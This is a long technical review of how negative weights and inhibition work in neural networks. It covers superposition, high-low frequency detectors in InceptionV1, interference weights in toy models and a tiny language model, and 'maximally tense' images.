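The network has a neuron for cars in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixing is "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs and then combined them. They explain this as superposition, which saves neurons. The mixing does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can still recover the dog feature.

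A polysemantic neuron in a later layer, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle property they share, such as a pair of round shapes side by side.

Suppose that a neuron for dogs and cars has a weight of −0.5 to a later neuron for cats and trucks. Dogs and cars then each count against both cats and trucks. Perhaps only one of these four effects, dogs counting against cats, was useful in training, and other weights make up for the other three. We couldn't tell this from the −0.5 alone. Olah and colleagues generalize the problem to two connected neurons with five meanings each, where a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

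Editing the weight doesn't solve the problem, because setting it to zero removes all 25 connections at once. If the network then confuses dogs with cats, we learn that one of the 25 mattered, but not whether the other 24 do. Attribution does slightly better, because on a photograph that contains a dog and no car, we know which meaning of the earlier neuron is active, although the later neuron's response is still ambiguous.

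Hamblin and colleagues use a similar idea to separate the functions of polysemantic neurons. For a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal objects, they grouped the images and extracted a smaller circuit for each group. Their method works on the paths through the network, whereas the sparse autoencoders that Gorton used replace the neurons with new features. Gorton calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original project, and they remain a difficulty years later. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports progress on superposition but leaves understanding the network on a larger scale to future work.

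### Detectors that nobody expected

The Circuits team found fifteen neurons in mixed3a, an early layer of an image classifier, that didn't match anything they had expected, such as curves, cars or dogs. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) conclude in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that each one responds to a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness varies across the image, so it is high in sharply focused fur and low in a blurred background. This contrast often marks an object's edge, but the neurons also fire elsewhere, such as where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

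The weights mostly support the view that each detector creates its preferred orientation by arranging unoriented inputs in space, rather than inheriting it from inputs that are already oriented. The strongest inputs fall into two groups, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures, and all the detectors use the same two groups. For one detector, the high-frequency group might excite on the left and inhibit on the right, while the low-frequency group does the opposite. Another detector has the same arrangement rotated to a different angle.

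To check that the groups were real, the researchers factorized the weights. For detector d, position s in its grid and input neuron i, the approximation is

W(d, s, i) ≈ H(d, s)u(i) + L(d, s)v(i)

The lists u and v record how much each input neuron belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups, and cannot contain negative numbers. All the inhibition therefore appears in the grids H and L, which can be shown as two small pictures for each detector instead of one for every input neuron. The two grids have nearly opposite signs, with one factor exciting where the other inhibits.

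InceptionV1's design may make this result look cleaner than it otherwise would. The expanded weights here pass through a narrow intermediate layer, which already forces them into something like a small number of factors. But Schubert and colleagues found similar factors in networks without this layer, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows why the detector needs negative weights. The detector should respond to fine texture on the left and blur on the right. A and L are the activities of the high- and low-frequency inputs on the left, and A′ and L′ are the activities of those on the right.

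| Image | Sum without inhibition, A + L′ | Sum with inhibition, A − L + L′ − A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Texture left, blur right | 2 | 2 |
| The same at half strength | 1 | 1 |
| Texture on both sides | 1 | 0 |
| Blur on both sides | 1 | 0 |
| Blur left, texture right | 0 | −2 |

Without inhibition, a faint boundary gives the same sum as a uniform texture, just as a faint arch gave the same sum as a strong cup. With inhibition, both uniform images give zero, and the reversed boundary gives a strongly negative sum.

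### A strong connection with a weight of zero

In the next layer, high-low frequency detectors contribute mainly to boundary detectors. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest weights from them, eight detect boundaries. One of these, mixed3b 345, detects vertical boundaries by combining evidence from edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines and changes in frequency. It responds in roughly the same way whichever side has the finer texture. A boundary across the middle of an object is evidence that the object is not in one piece, so negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at that position let a neuron respond only to a continuous surface.

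To ignore which side is which, a boundary detector can add together two high-low frequency detectors with opposite preferences. Suppose that the inputs on the right are silent. On the left, the two detectors and the boundary detector B are then

D1 = ReLU(A − L)

D2 = ReLU(L − A)

B = D1 + D2

| A | L | D1 | D2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
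| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A excites B when L is 0, where raising A from 0 to 1 raises B from 0 to 1, but suppresses B when L is 1, where the same change lowers B from 1 to 0. To find the expanded weight from A to B, we multiply the weights along each path and add the results. The path through D1 gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the path through D2 gives −1 × 1 = −1, so the total is zero. The expanded weight from L to B is also zero, so the expanded weights alone would suggest that B is unconnected to A and L, the only two inputs that affect it.

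The inputs on the right also cancel in the expanded weights, because D2's sum is D1's with every sign reversed. Yet B is 2 for a full-strength boundary in either direction and 0 for both uniform images. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in the real network, where a neuron two layers before mixed3b 345 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed it, but the neuron's influence cancels out in the expanded weights.

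The dog-head circuit has the same structure. In the simplified version, the expanded weight from the left-facing evidence p to the final neuron is 1 − k, which falls to zero as the mutual inhibition approaches full strength. So the more sharply a network separates two cases before joining them, the less of the connection is visible in the expanded weights.

Expanded weights can still be useful when all the paths agree. Voss and colleagues examined a neuron that responds to black and white in the centre of its area. Its strongest inputs were five detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back showed their joint effect, a response to the absence of colour in the centre. This would have been harder to notice if the five detectors had been displayed separately.

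For cases with cancellation, Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the slope of the later neuron's activity with respect to the earlier one's on particular images, or finding the largest slope that any image can produce. In the example, the slope of B with respect to A is 1 when A is greater than L and −1 when A is less, so a few images would show both effects. It would also help to report the positive and negative paths separately, as +1 and −1, instead of adding them. All these methods lose some of the simplicity that made expanded weights attractive, because a single number can't describe a connection whose sign depends on another input.

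The names of the boundary detectors are also less certain than this account suggests. Schubert and colleagues use mixed3b 376 as another example of an object boundary detector. Gorton found that it prefers fur on one side. The sparse autoencoder appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both at the same orientation. A negative weight into this neuron might help compute either feature or both.

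### What hindsight can hide

Olah and colleagues write that high-low frequency detectors confused them at first but are "simple and elegant" in retrospect. The neurons may really have a simple structure that took time to recognise. But people are also good at finding explanations that fit what they have already seen, and these can feel just as simple. Researchers can distinguish the two by making predictions before they look, because an explanation made to fit one set of observations need not fit the next. Statistical controls can help by showing how often a plausible explanation turns up by chance.

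Much of the evidence for the high-low frequency reading came after the researchers had seen the weights, though some of it could have contradicted that reading. They named the two factors from feature visualizations, then measured how the factors responded to new patterns of known frequency. The responses matched the names, but this was a fairly easy test because the visualizations had already shown fine and coarse textures. The researchers also found the same pair of factors in other networks, which is harder to attribute to after-the-fact interpretation because they had no control over those networks' weights.

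One neuron in the layer before the detectors fit this interpretation less well. It responds to contrasts between textures, so it seemed to have its own orientation, which it could pass on to the detectors. If it did, its weights to one of the detectors should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle, but they resembled the weights from ordinary high-frequency neurons. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the neuron may respond more strongly to high frequencies. This is reasonable, but it is an after-the-fact explanation for weights that didn't match the interpretation. Showing the neuron uniform patterns of each frequency would test it.

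An explanation can also fit well and later be replaced by another that fits the same neurons. Some curve-detecting neurons respond again when the curve has rotated half a turn, instead of a full one. Fel and colleagues, who describe the curve detectors as one continuous loop instead of separate units, attribute this to a wave in the loop that repeats twice per turn. Their account is also neat, but still needs testing on new predictions.

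The most ambitious forecast was that high-low frequency detectors might turn up in animal brains. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that some neuroscientists thought this might happen, and wrote that finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in brains would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues found something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, and used it to generate twenty very different images that should all excite the same neuron. The next day they showed such images to the same mice. The images excited their target neurons about 75 per cent as strongly as each neuron's single best image, compared with a predicted 85 per cent.

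For many neurons, the images had one part with a fixed pattern and another that could contain any piece of a particular texture. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, 77 per cent preferred higher frequencies in the varying part. The method did not assume any contrast in frequency, so the resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is more impressive. But the 2020 suggestion did not specify a species, a brain area or a proportion of neurons, which made it easier to satisfy than a precise prediction. The frequency comparisons also relied on the trained network, and on natural image patches the correlations between frequency and predicted response were weak, with medians of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the varying part.

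The mouse results therefore support the claim that the feature is natural for a visual system to have more than they support the reading of its weights. Ding and colleagues traced connections only between excitatory neurons, using a separate dataset that combined recordings with electron microscopy, so we don't yet know whether inhibition sets one side against the other in mice, as it does in InceptionV1.

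## Small networks that use negative weights to cancel interference

When InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over dog neurons, some of the weights leaving those neurons may exist only to make up for the mixing. This is hard to check in a real image classifier because nobody knows in advance which features it should have or how they should be connected. Researchers have therefore trained much smaller networks on artificial data, choosing the features and correct outputs themselves so that connections the task does not require are easy to spot.

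### Why sparse features can share a neuron

A feature is sparse if it is usually absent. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to pass a list of sparse features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and then to recover the list.

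In the smallest case, two features share one hidden number:

h = x1 − x2

output 1 = ReLU(h), output 2 = ReLU(−h)

If only x1 is active, output 1 equals x1. The sum for output 2 is −x1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore recovers either feature perfectly when the other is inactive. If both are 1, h is 0 and both outputs are wrong.

Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected squared error over both outputs is then p²/3. If the hidden number stored only one feature and the output for the other were always zero, the error would be p/3. At p = 0.05, sharing the hidden number produces a twentieth of that error. If both features are always active, sharing has no advantage, and storing one feature while outputting the average of the other would give a lower error.

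This works because x1 affects output 2 with a negative sign. If the network stored both features with a weight of 1, each would trigger the other's output. Elhage and colleagues call any unwanted effect of one feature on another's output interference. They show that with a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, and that their networks learn negative rather than positive interference where possible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also treats positive overlap between features as the harmful kind. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign would cause the same error, and storing more features than dimensions would never reduce the total error.

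Networks cannot always avoid positive interference. When Elhage and colleagues made five features sparse enough, a network with two hidden dimensions arranged them as a pentagon. If every feature has length 1, each overlaps by about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive overlap but also lowers every real signal by the same amount. An inhibitory neuron can be more selective, because it subtracts only when the interfering feature is present.

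### The asymmetric motif

Elhage and colleagues found such neurons in networks trained to output the absolute value of each input. A network can compute this exactly with two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned to do so. They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons. Each neuron still served a single feature when each feature was active 30 per cent of the time, but every neuron served many features when each feature was active 0.1 per cent of the time.

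In a network with a small amount of sharing, they found two instances of a pattern that they call asymmetric superposition. Each consists of two neurons. The first serves two features, a and b, with input weights of 2 and −1/2 in their example:

h = ReLU(2a − b/2)

The neuron has reciprocal output weights, so it adds h/2 to the output for a and 2h to the output for b. It handles positive values of a and negative values of b, and other neurons handle the opposite signs.

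If a is 1 and b is 0, h is 2. The neuron correctly adds 1 to a's output but also adds 4 to b's output, which should be zero. If b is −1 and a is 0, h is 1/2, so the neuron correctly adds 1 to b's output and only 1/4 to a's. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1, each feature would wrongly add 1 to the other's output. The uneven weights make one error large and the other small, so the network has one serious error to correct instead of two.

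The second neuron corrects it by strongly inhibiting b's output when a is positive. As an invented example, this neuron could compute ReLU(a) and have a weight of −5 to b's output.

| a | b | Output for a | Output for b without inhibition | Output for b with inhibition | Correct output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

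In the first row, the inhibition lowers b's sum from 4 to −1, turning positive interference into negative interference, which the output ReLU removes. Any weight of −4 or lower would have the same result in that row, so training does not have to find an exact value. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the network misses b when a is also active. A weight of exactly −4 would correct that row, but the network would still miss b when both features are 1. Sparse features are seldom active together, so these mistakes are rare enough to be acceptable.

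The second neuron presumably also has another function. Two features need four neurons when nothing is shared, and this arrangement also needs four if one of them only detects positive values of a.

The −5 connection cancels interference that a causes in b's output through a shared neuron. Someone who knew what both ends of the connection stood for would probably misread it as "a is evidence against b", although the two features are independent. Ablation could easily reinforce this mistake, because removing the connection makes b's output respond to a, as the misreading predicts. A better test would also remove the connection from a to the shared neuron. If b's output is then correct whenever a is present, the negative weight was only cancelling interference.

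### What happens as neurons run short

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) repeated the absolute-value experiment with six features and hidden layers of 12, 10, 8 and 6 neurons. They gave each network twelve inputs, each with one feature set to 1 or −1 and the others set to zero. For every input and output, they calculated each hidden neuron's attribution, summed the positive and negative attributions separately, and displayed the sums in a matrix of inputs by outputs.

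With 12 neurons, each input excited its own output and had no effect on any other. With fewer neurons, excitation and inhibition appeared between unrelated features, and both grew as the hidden layer shrank. Excitation still exceeded inhibition only where the input and output matched, so the right outputs became active. A network with six neurons would seem to work much like one with twelve if judged only by its answers.

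The same researchers also trained networks to compute XOR separately on six pairs of inputs. With enough neurons, turning on both members of a pair excited that pair's output through an "or" neuron and inhibited it through an "and" neuron, much as in the hand-built XOR network. This inhibition is part of the computation and would be needed with any number of neurons. With too few neurons, excitation and inhibition also appeared at the outputs for the other five pairs, even though the input was irrelevant to them.

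The two kinds of inhibition can look almost identical. In the hand-built XOR network, the output receives +2 and −2 when both inputs are on. In the asymmetric motif example, b's output receives +4 and −5 when a is 1. Both outputs are zero because a negative weight cancels excitation. But XOR needs that excitation when only one input is on, while b's output never needs any excitation from a.

To apply this distinction, we have to know what the output is supposed to compute. Hamblin and colleagues point out that in a real image classifier, this is usually what researchers are trying to find out. They suggest that interference should affect many features at once, and they look for this indirect sign in networks trained on photographs.

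### Witnesses against an answer

The meaning of a negative weight is easier to state when a network evaluates logical formulas. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer to decide whether such formulas were true. They call a hidden neuron a positive witness if its output weight is positive, because its activity counts as evidence for "true", and a negative witness if its output weight is negative.

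One formula required at least one variable to be on in each of eight pairs. Most of the hidden neurons became negative witnesses, which detect pairs with both variables off. An idealised negative witness computes ReLU(1 − x3 − x11), which is 1 only if x3 and x11 are both off. A single failed pair makes the whole formula false, so the negative output weights of these neurons represent real evidence against the formula being true.

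Another formula was true if both variables in at least one of eight pairs were on. The positive witnesses detected complete pairs, but the pairs shared neurons. One witness responded to four pairs, so it could not distinguish x3 and its partner x11 from x3 and x4, which belong to different pairs. Six positive witnesses had positive weights from both x3 and x11, and two had positive weights from both x3 and x4, so x3 and x4 together still produced some evidence for "true".

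A negative witness offset this false signal. It had positive weights from both x3 and x4, so the wrong combination activated it, and it then lowered the output. Its weights from x3 and x11 had opposite signs, so the correct pair hardly activated it. Adler and colleagues describe the negative witnesses in this network as essentially computing XOR within each pair, because they respond when one variable is on without its partner.

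It is hard to say whether this inhibition is evidence that the formula is false or clean-up of interference. An incomplete pair does not make the formula false, since another pair may be complete, and much of the inhibition is needed only because the positive witnesses respond to wrong combinations. But among inputs with the same number of variables on, those that make the formula false contain more incomplete pairs. One negative weight can therefore both cancel interference and use a real statistical clue.

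This network had 16 hidden neurons for eight pairs, so it did not have to share neurons between pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds shared arrangements because there are many more of them than arrangements with one neuron per pair. If so, weights that cancel interference may be common even in networks with more neurons than they need.

Negative witnesses mattered more when each group had four variables and the formula was true if any group was complete. Half of the training examples were false, and most of these were near misses, with three of the four variables on. One common pattern in the negative witnesses, when idealised, has input weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2, and a bias of 1. When the fourth variable is on, the sum is 3 minus the number of the others that are on, so the neuron outputs zero only if the group is complete. In networks with 32 hidden neurons and four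 groups, the positive witnesses reached their final patterns while the training error was still around 55 per cent. The error disappeared only once the −1, −1, −1, 2 pattern had spread among the negative witnesses.

The number of negative witnesses also depended on the training data. With equal numbers of true and false examples, about half of the hidden neurons had negative output weights, but when 90 per cent of the examples were true, very few did. So the proportion of negative weights in a layer may partly reflect the mix of examples it was trained on.

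Adler and colleagues also tried ignoring the negative witnesses in a network that detected four consecutive ones in a string of 128 digits. They wrote a simple rule that used only the positive witnesses. The rule gave false alarms on 6.8 per cent of inputs without such a run and missed 7.7 per cent of real runs, compared with 0.7 and 1.7 per cent for the whole network. The positive witnesses evidently carry most of the information. But the rule also replaced the network's own way of combining them, so the difference in error rates doesn't isolate what the negative witnesses add.

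### Weights that remain after the features are found

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, argue that interference would remain a problem even after a method such as a sparse autoencoder had separated the features. They study virtual weights, which are expanded weights between features. In the two-feature network above, x1 has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and −1 to the output for x2. The −1 wrongly suggests that x1 is evidence against x2, even though we know exactly what both features are. Olah et al. call such a connection an interference weight.

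One way to separate real weights from interference is to compare each weight with its value in an ideal network where features share nothing, and count the difference as interference. Another is to remove each weight and measure the change in the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Under this second definition, a weight is real if removing it noticeably increases the loss.

Olah and colleagues stress that the two definitions differ, and the asymmetric motif shows why this matters for negative weights. An ideal network would have no connection from a to b's output, so the invented weight of −5 would be pure interference by the first definition. Removing it brings back a false response, so it would be real by the second. The second definition can identify weights that do nothing useful, but it cannot distinguish weights that provide evidence against a feature from weights that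 cancel interference caused by shared storage.

In one experiment, two networks trained from different random starting points each stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. They learned similar real weights, all clearly positive, but their interference weights were unrelated. In a second experiment, a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions had to reproduce a random pattern of connections. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones was not enough to separate them. Measures based on how often or how strongly a weight acts looked promising when judged by how much useful effect on the loss they retained. The note describes all of these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

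Every intended connection in both of these experiments was zero or positive, so any negative weight was interference by the first definition. The experiments therefore also cannot show how well any measure separates meaningful inhibition from interference. A task like the six XOR pairs, which requires some inhibition even with plenty of neurons, would be a better test.

Another experiment in the note used two groups of 100 features that never occurred together. Some of the weights between the groups were very large and negative. Such interference does little harm, because a feature cannot suppress another that is already absent. Reading one of these weights as "this feature rules out that one" gives the right prediction about the data, even though it is the wrong explanation of why the weight exists. Two later papers also question whether interference is always noise. *From Data Statistics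 to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that when features tend to occur together, interference between them can reinforce the correct signal. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that interference depends on which features occur together as well as on how much their directions overlap.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used the toy model from the Anthropic note to test a method that learns to rank weights by importance. Keeping only the top-ranked weights lowered the model's loss, which suggests that many of the discarded weights were harmful. However, another attribution method, Stepless IG, was best at finding the connections that the experimenters had built into the task, so the weights that most help a network are evidently not always the ones that best reveal its intended procedure.

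### Interference weights in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using more interpretable features, and calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits.

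In one example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output raises the score for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the prediction worse, but it usually has little effect because other paths lower the score for "utions" far enough. Each of those paths might look like evidence against "utions", although it only helps offset the error from this weight.

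Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.38. Ranking weights by effectiveness worked much better than ranking them by size, except for negative weights from features to logits. Across the whole model, negative weights accounted for a little under a third of total effectiveness.

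In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average and about 40 per cent were harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects totalled about 13 times the harmful ones. So interference weights are numerous but mostly weak, and removing them would still leave tens of millions of weights to read. The researchers suspect that a better ranking would not help much, but that a better choice of features might.

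Some of the negative weights were easy to interpret. A feature for Chinese text had its strongest negative weights to tokens in Latin script, such as "European". Another feature was active on line breaks in blocks of computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and its strongest negative weights came from other whitespace tokens. The position weights were misleading because a second path through attention almost cancelled their variation. Attention excited the feature on both line breaks and other whitespace in the right kind of code, and the negative weights kept it inactive on the other whitespace.

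Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effect by subtracting its contribution and recalculating the feature's activity. By that measure, the negative weights from whitespace were among the most effective inputs to the line-break feature. A measure based on slopes would have missed part of this inhibition, because the slope is zero when a feature is inactive, and a weight that silences the feature would therefore score zero.

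## What negative weights do in image classifiers

Researchers usually find out what a neuron detects by collecting the images that activate it most. To study its negative weights, they could instead collect the images that push its sum furthest below zero. Hamblin and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on inhibition, call these maximally inhibiting images and argue that they explain little. A ReLU turns a sum of −1 and a sum of −50 into the same zero, so nothing later in the network depends on the difference. Training adjusts a weight only according to its effect on the output, so it does not favour −50 over −1.

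This argument depends on the activation function. The problem applies in full to InceptionV1 because it uses ReLUs. Many language models use smoother functions such as GELU, which turn slightly negative sums into small negative outputs. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, conclude that a sparse group of neurons in such models uses negative sums to process syntax.

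### Guessing a feature's opposite

In InceptionV1's first layer, the images that most inhibit a unit look like the ones that most excite it, but with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. This is probably because each unit takes a weighted sum of pixel values, so flipping the sign of every pixel value flips the sign of the sum, apart from the bias. Pixel values can be negative because image networks usually measure them from an average. Later layers receive only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a pattern of activity there has no exact opposite.

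Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people could guess what inhibits a feature from what excites it. They recruited 48 participants online and used 15 features each from an early, a middle and a late layer. Each feature was a direction, found by sorting the layer's activity into 1,000 clusters. In each trial, a participant saw six image crops that strongly excited a feature and chose from nine others: one that also strongly excited it, the one that inhibited it most, and seven distractors. The participant picked the exciting crop first and then the inhibiting one, and learned the right answers after every trial.

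Participants recognised the new exciting crop well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting crop in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). The distractors had to produce a lot of activity in the layer as a whole, so participants couldn't find the inhibiting crop just by looking for the one full of content.

The feedback may have made the first layer easier still, because a participant who noticed the reversed colours could use the same rule for all 15 features. Participants saw examples only of what excited a feature, so their failure in the later layers doesn't show that the inhibiting images are meaningless. Duck bills might reliably inhibit a banana detector, for example, but participants couldn't have learned that from pictures of bananas.

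In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) showed people the images that a unit responded to most, the images it responded to least, both kinds, or neither. People then chose which of two new images would produce the larger response. For ten units from ResNet50, an image classifier, people who saw both kinds did about as well as people who saw only the images the unit responded to most. People who saw only the images it responded to least did worse.

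Gondur and colleagues trained a second network to predict the responses of ResNet50 units. It did substantially better when trained on both the most and the least exciting images than on the most exciting ones alone. They suggest that a network trained only on images of dogs may concentrate on small differences between breeds and never learn that a dog detector ignores cats and airplanes. The least exciting images evidently contain information about the limits of what a unit responds to, but people find it hard to see.

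### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin and colleagues propose looking at maximally tense images instead, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. To find them, they calculate an attribution for each unit i in an earlier layer:

Si = hi × ∂f/∂hi

Here hi is the unit's activity, f is the feature's value before the ReLU, and ∂f/∂hi is the slope of f with respect to hi. They then add up the positive and negative attributions separately. E⁺ is the sum of the positive ones, E⁻ is the total size of the negative ones, and the method relies on the approximation

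f ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

If the earlier layer feeds directly into the feature, E⁺ − E⁻ equals f except for the bias. Across several layers the approximation could be badly wrong, so the researchers tested it on 20 class logits in several models, using ImageNet's validation images. The correlation between f and E⁺ − E⁻ was close to perfect for most layers. It was poor for attributions measured from the pixels, and batch normalization, a step that rescales activity, also weakened it. But correlation doesn't reveal a constant offset, and even a small one could matter for tense images, where the two sums nearly cancel.

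An example with invented numbers shows why tense images are informative. An arch detector has a bias of zero, positive weights from early arch detectors, and negative weights from early cup detectors.

| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Sum | Output | Output without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arch | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cup | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Arch and cup together | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

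The cup inhibits the detector most, but removing the negative weights doesn't change the detector's output for the cup, because there is no excitation to cancel. Removing them changes the output most for the tense image, which then triggers the detector at full strength. In general, if the bias is zero, removing the negative weights into a unit raises its output by the smaller of E⁺ and E⁻. When E⁺ is larger, the output rises from E⁺ − E⁻ to E⁺. When E⁻ is larger, it rises from zero to E⁺. Inhibition therefore has a large effect only when E⁺ and E⁻ are both large.

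### A curve detector under tension

Hamblin and colleagues tried this on neuron 379 in mixed3b, a curve detector the Circuits team had studied. As expected, some curves only excited it, opposing curves only inhibited it, and patches of uniform colour did neither. Other images had large values of both E⁺ and E⁻.

To see where in the image the excitation and inhibition came from, the researchers added up the attributions at each position. In some tense images, the two came from different places. These images were easy to understand because they had a curve in the preferred orientation at the usual position and an inhibiting curve somewhere else.

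In other images, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, so a map of positions could not explain what was happening. One possible cause is that the early arch detectors respond weakly to cups, and the inhibition in the curve circuit removes this response. A single piece of line would then cause both the excitation and the inhibition. But a polysemantic unit in the earlier layer could produce the same map, and the excitation might then have nothing to do with curves.

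The researchers therefore generated two images for each tense image. They adjusted the pixels of one until activity in the earlier layer resembled the positive attributions, and those of the other until it resembled the negative attributions. They checked this method on 20 units in each of five layers and found that the first kind of image excited the target unit and the second kind inhibited it. This confirms the signs of the attributions, though a person could still mislabel either image.

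They also combined many such images into a map of the different ways to excite or inhibit one feature. Another neuron in the same layer, number 9, appears to be inhibited by low frequencies. On the map, the useful inhibition occurs where low frequencies appear together with something that excites the neuron, and it keeps the response to such images moderate. The most inhibiting images alone might instead suggest that the neuron signals the absence of low frequencies.

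Tense images identify cases where the negative weights should matter, but only removing the weights tests this directly. In a conference abstract, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) report removing them in "virtual lesioning" experiments. They propose that each feature has an "inhibitory feature surround" that makes its response selective, and write that the experiments support this. The abstract gives no measurements, so it's unclear how large the effects were or how many features showed them.

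### Many features, the same photographs

If the excitation in a tense image comes from interference, as it did in the small networks that the same group trained, the image can mislead someone who studies it to learn what the feature detects.

Hamblin and colleagues looked for signs of this in InceptionV1. They reasoned that if an image contains a feature that shares many neurons with others, it should produce large attributions for many later features at once. They chose 20 units in each layer, picked the m images with the largest total attributions for each unit, and calculated

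U = number of different images picked / 20m

U is 1 if no two units share an image, and 0.05 if all 20 units have the same images. When the researchers picked images by total attribution, U was much lower in the deeper layers. They had predicted this, because early features such as edges are not sparse. When they instead picked the images that most excited each unit, U stayed near 1 in every layer.

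Does this show superposition? There is a simpler explanation that the test doesn't exclude. For a unit in the next layer, the total attribution is

|w1|h1 + |w2|h2 + ... + |wn|hn

which tends to be large whenever the earlier layer is very active, whatever the unit detects. A few images that produce unusually high activity could then come top for almost every unit, even if no features shared neurons. Measuring attributions by the root of the sum of their squares, which gives less importance to activity spread thinly over many units, made the overlap somewhat smaller. Hamblin and colleagues take this as consistent with superposition, but it is equally consistent with high activity.

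The researchers considered whether the shared images simply contained many things, but found that they showed single objects, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. They took this as a point in favour of superposition. However, the network may detect many features in a single object. A dog's face may activate several of InceptionV1's neurons for parts of dogs. Because the network has to distinguish many breeds, it may also have many units for which a dog's face is real evidence, positive or negative.

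The test also didn't require the images to be tense, since an image that only excited a unit could still have a large total attribution. A fairer test would pick images by the smaller of E⁺ and E⁻, and compare only images with similar overall activity. Using features from a sparse autoencoder would also make the test fairer, because if superposition causes the overlap, separating the features should remove much of it.

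### Objects from positive weights, backgrounds from negative ones

Another way to study negative weights is to remove all the negative inputs to a unit and see how its preferred image changes. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (2026) did this for networks trained on ImageNet in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, and removed the positive inputs for comparison. Removing the positive inputs eliminated objects and low-frequency structure from the generated images, while removing the negative inputs mainly changed the background textures.

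Hamblin and colleagues started from Dale's law, a principle in neuroscience. As *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* explains, a neuron in the mammalian cortex either only excites or only inhibits other neurons, and excitatory neurons outnumber inhibitory ones by roughly four to one. A unit in an artificial network, by contrast, can excite some units and inhibit others. Hamblin's team found that slightly more than half of the weights were negative in every ImageNet model they examined.

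Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce measured how closely each unit obeys Dale's law with an index of how consistently its outgoing weights share one sign. Networks with a higher index in their output layer were also more accurate. But *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* notes that imposing the law typically makes performance slightly worse. The more consistent signs in accurate networks may be a side effect of something else.

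Specialisation is one possible explanation for high sign consistency. The signs of output-layer weights are partly a convention, because adding the same number to every weight leaving a unit changes every class's logit equally. One could make every output weight positive this way without changing any prediction. In practice, the usual training loss pushes some of a unit's outgoing weights up and others down by equal total amounts, so their average stays close to its starting value of about zero. A unit that detects something found in only ten of the 1,000 classes may therefore end up with ten large positive weights and 990 small negative ones. Its specialisation would give it very high sign consistency, even without any resemblance to biology.

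A negative output weight therefore means that a feature supports a class less than it supports the average class, not that it counts as evidence against the class in any absolute sense. Grass might have a negative weight to "goldfish" only because it has larger weights to many other classes.

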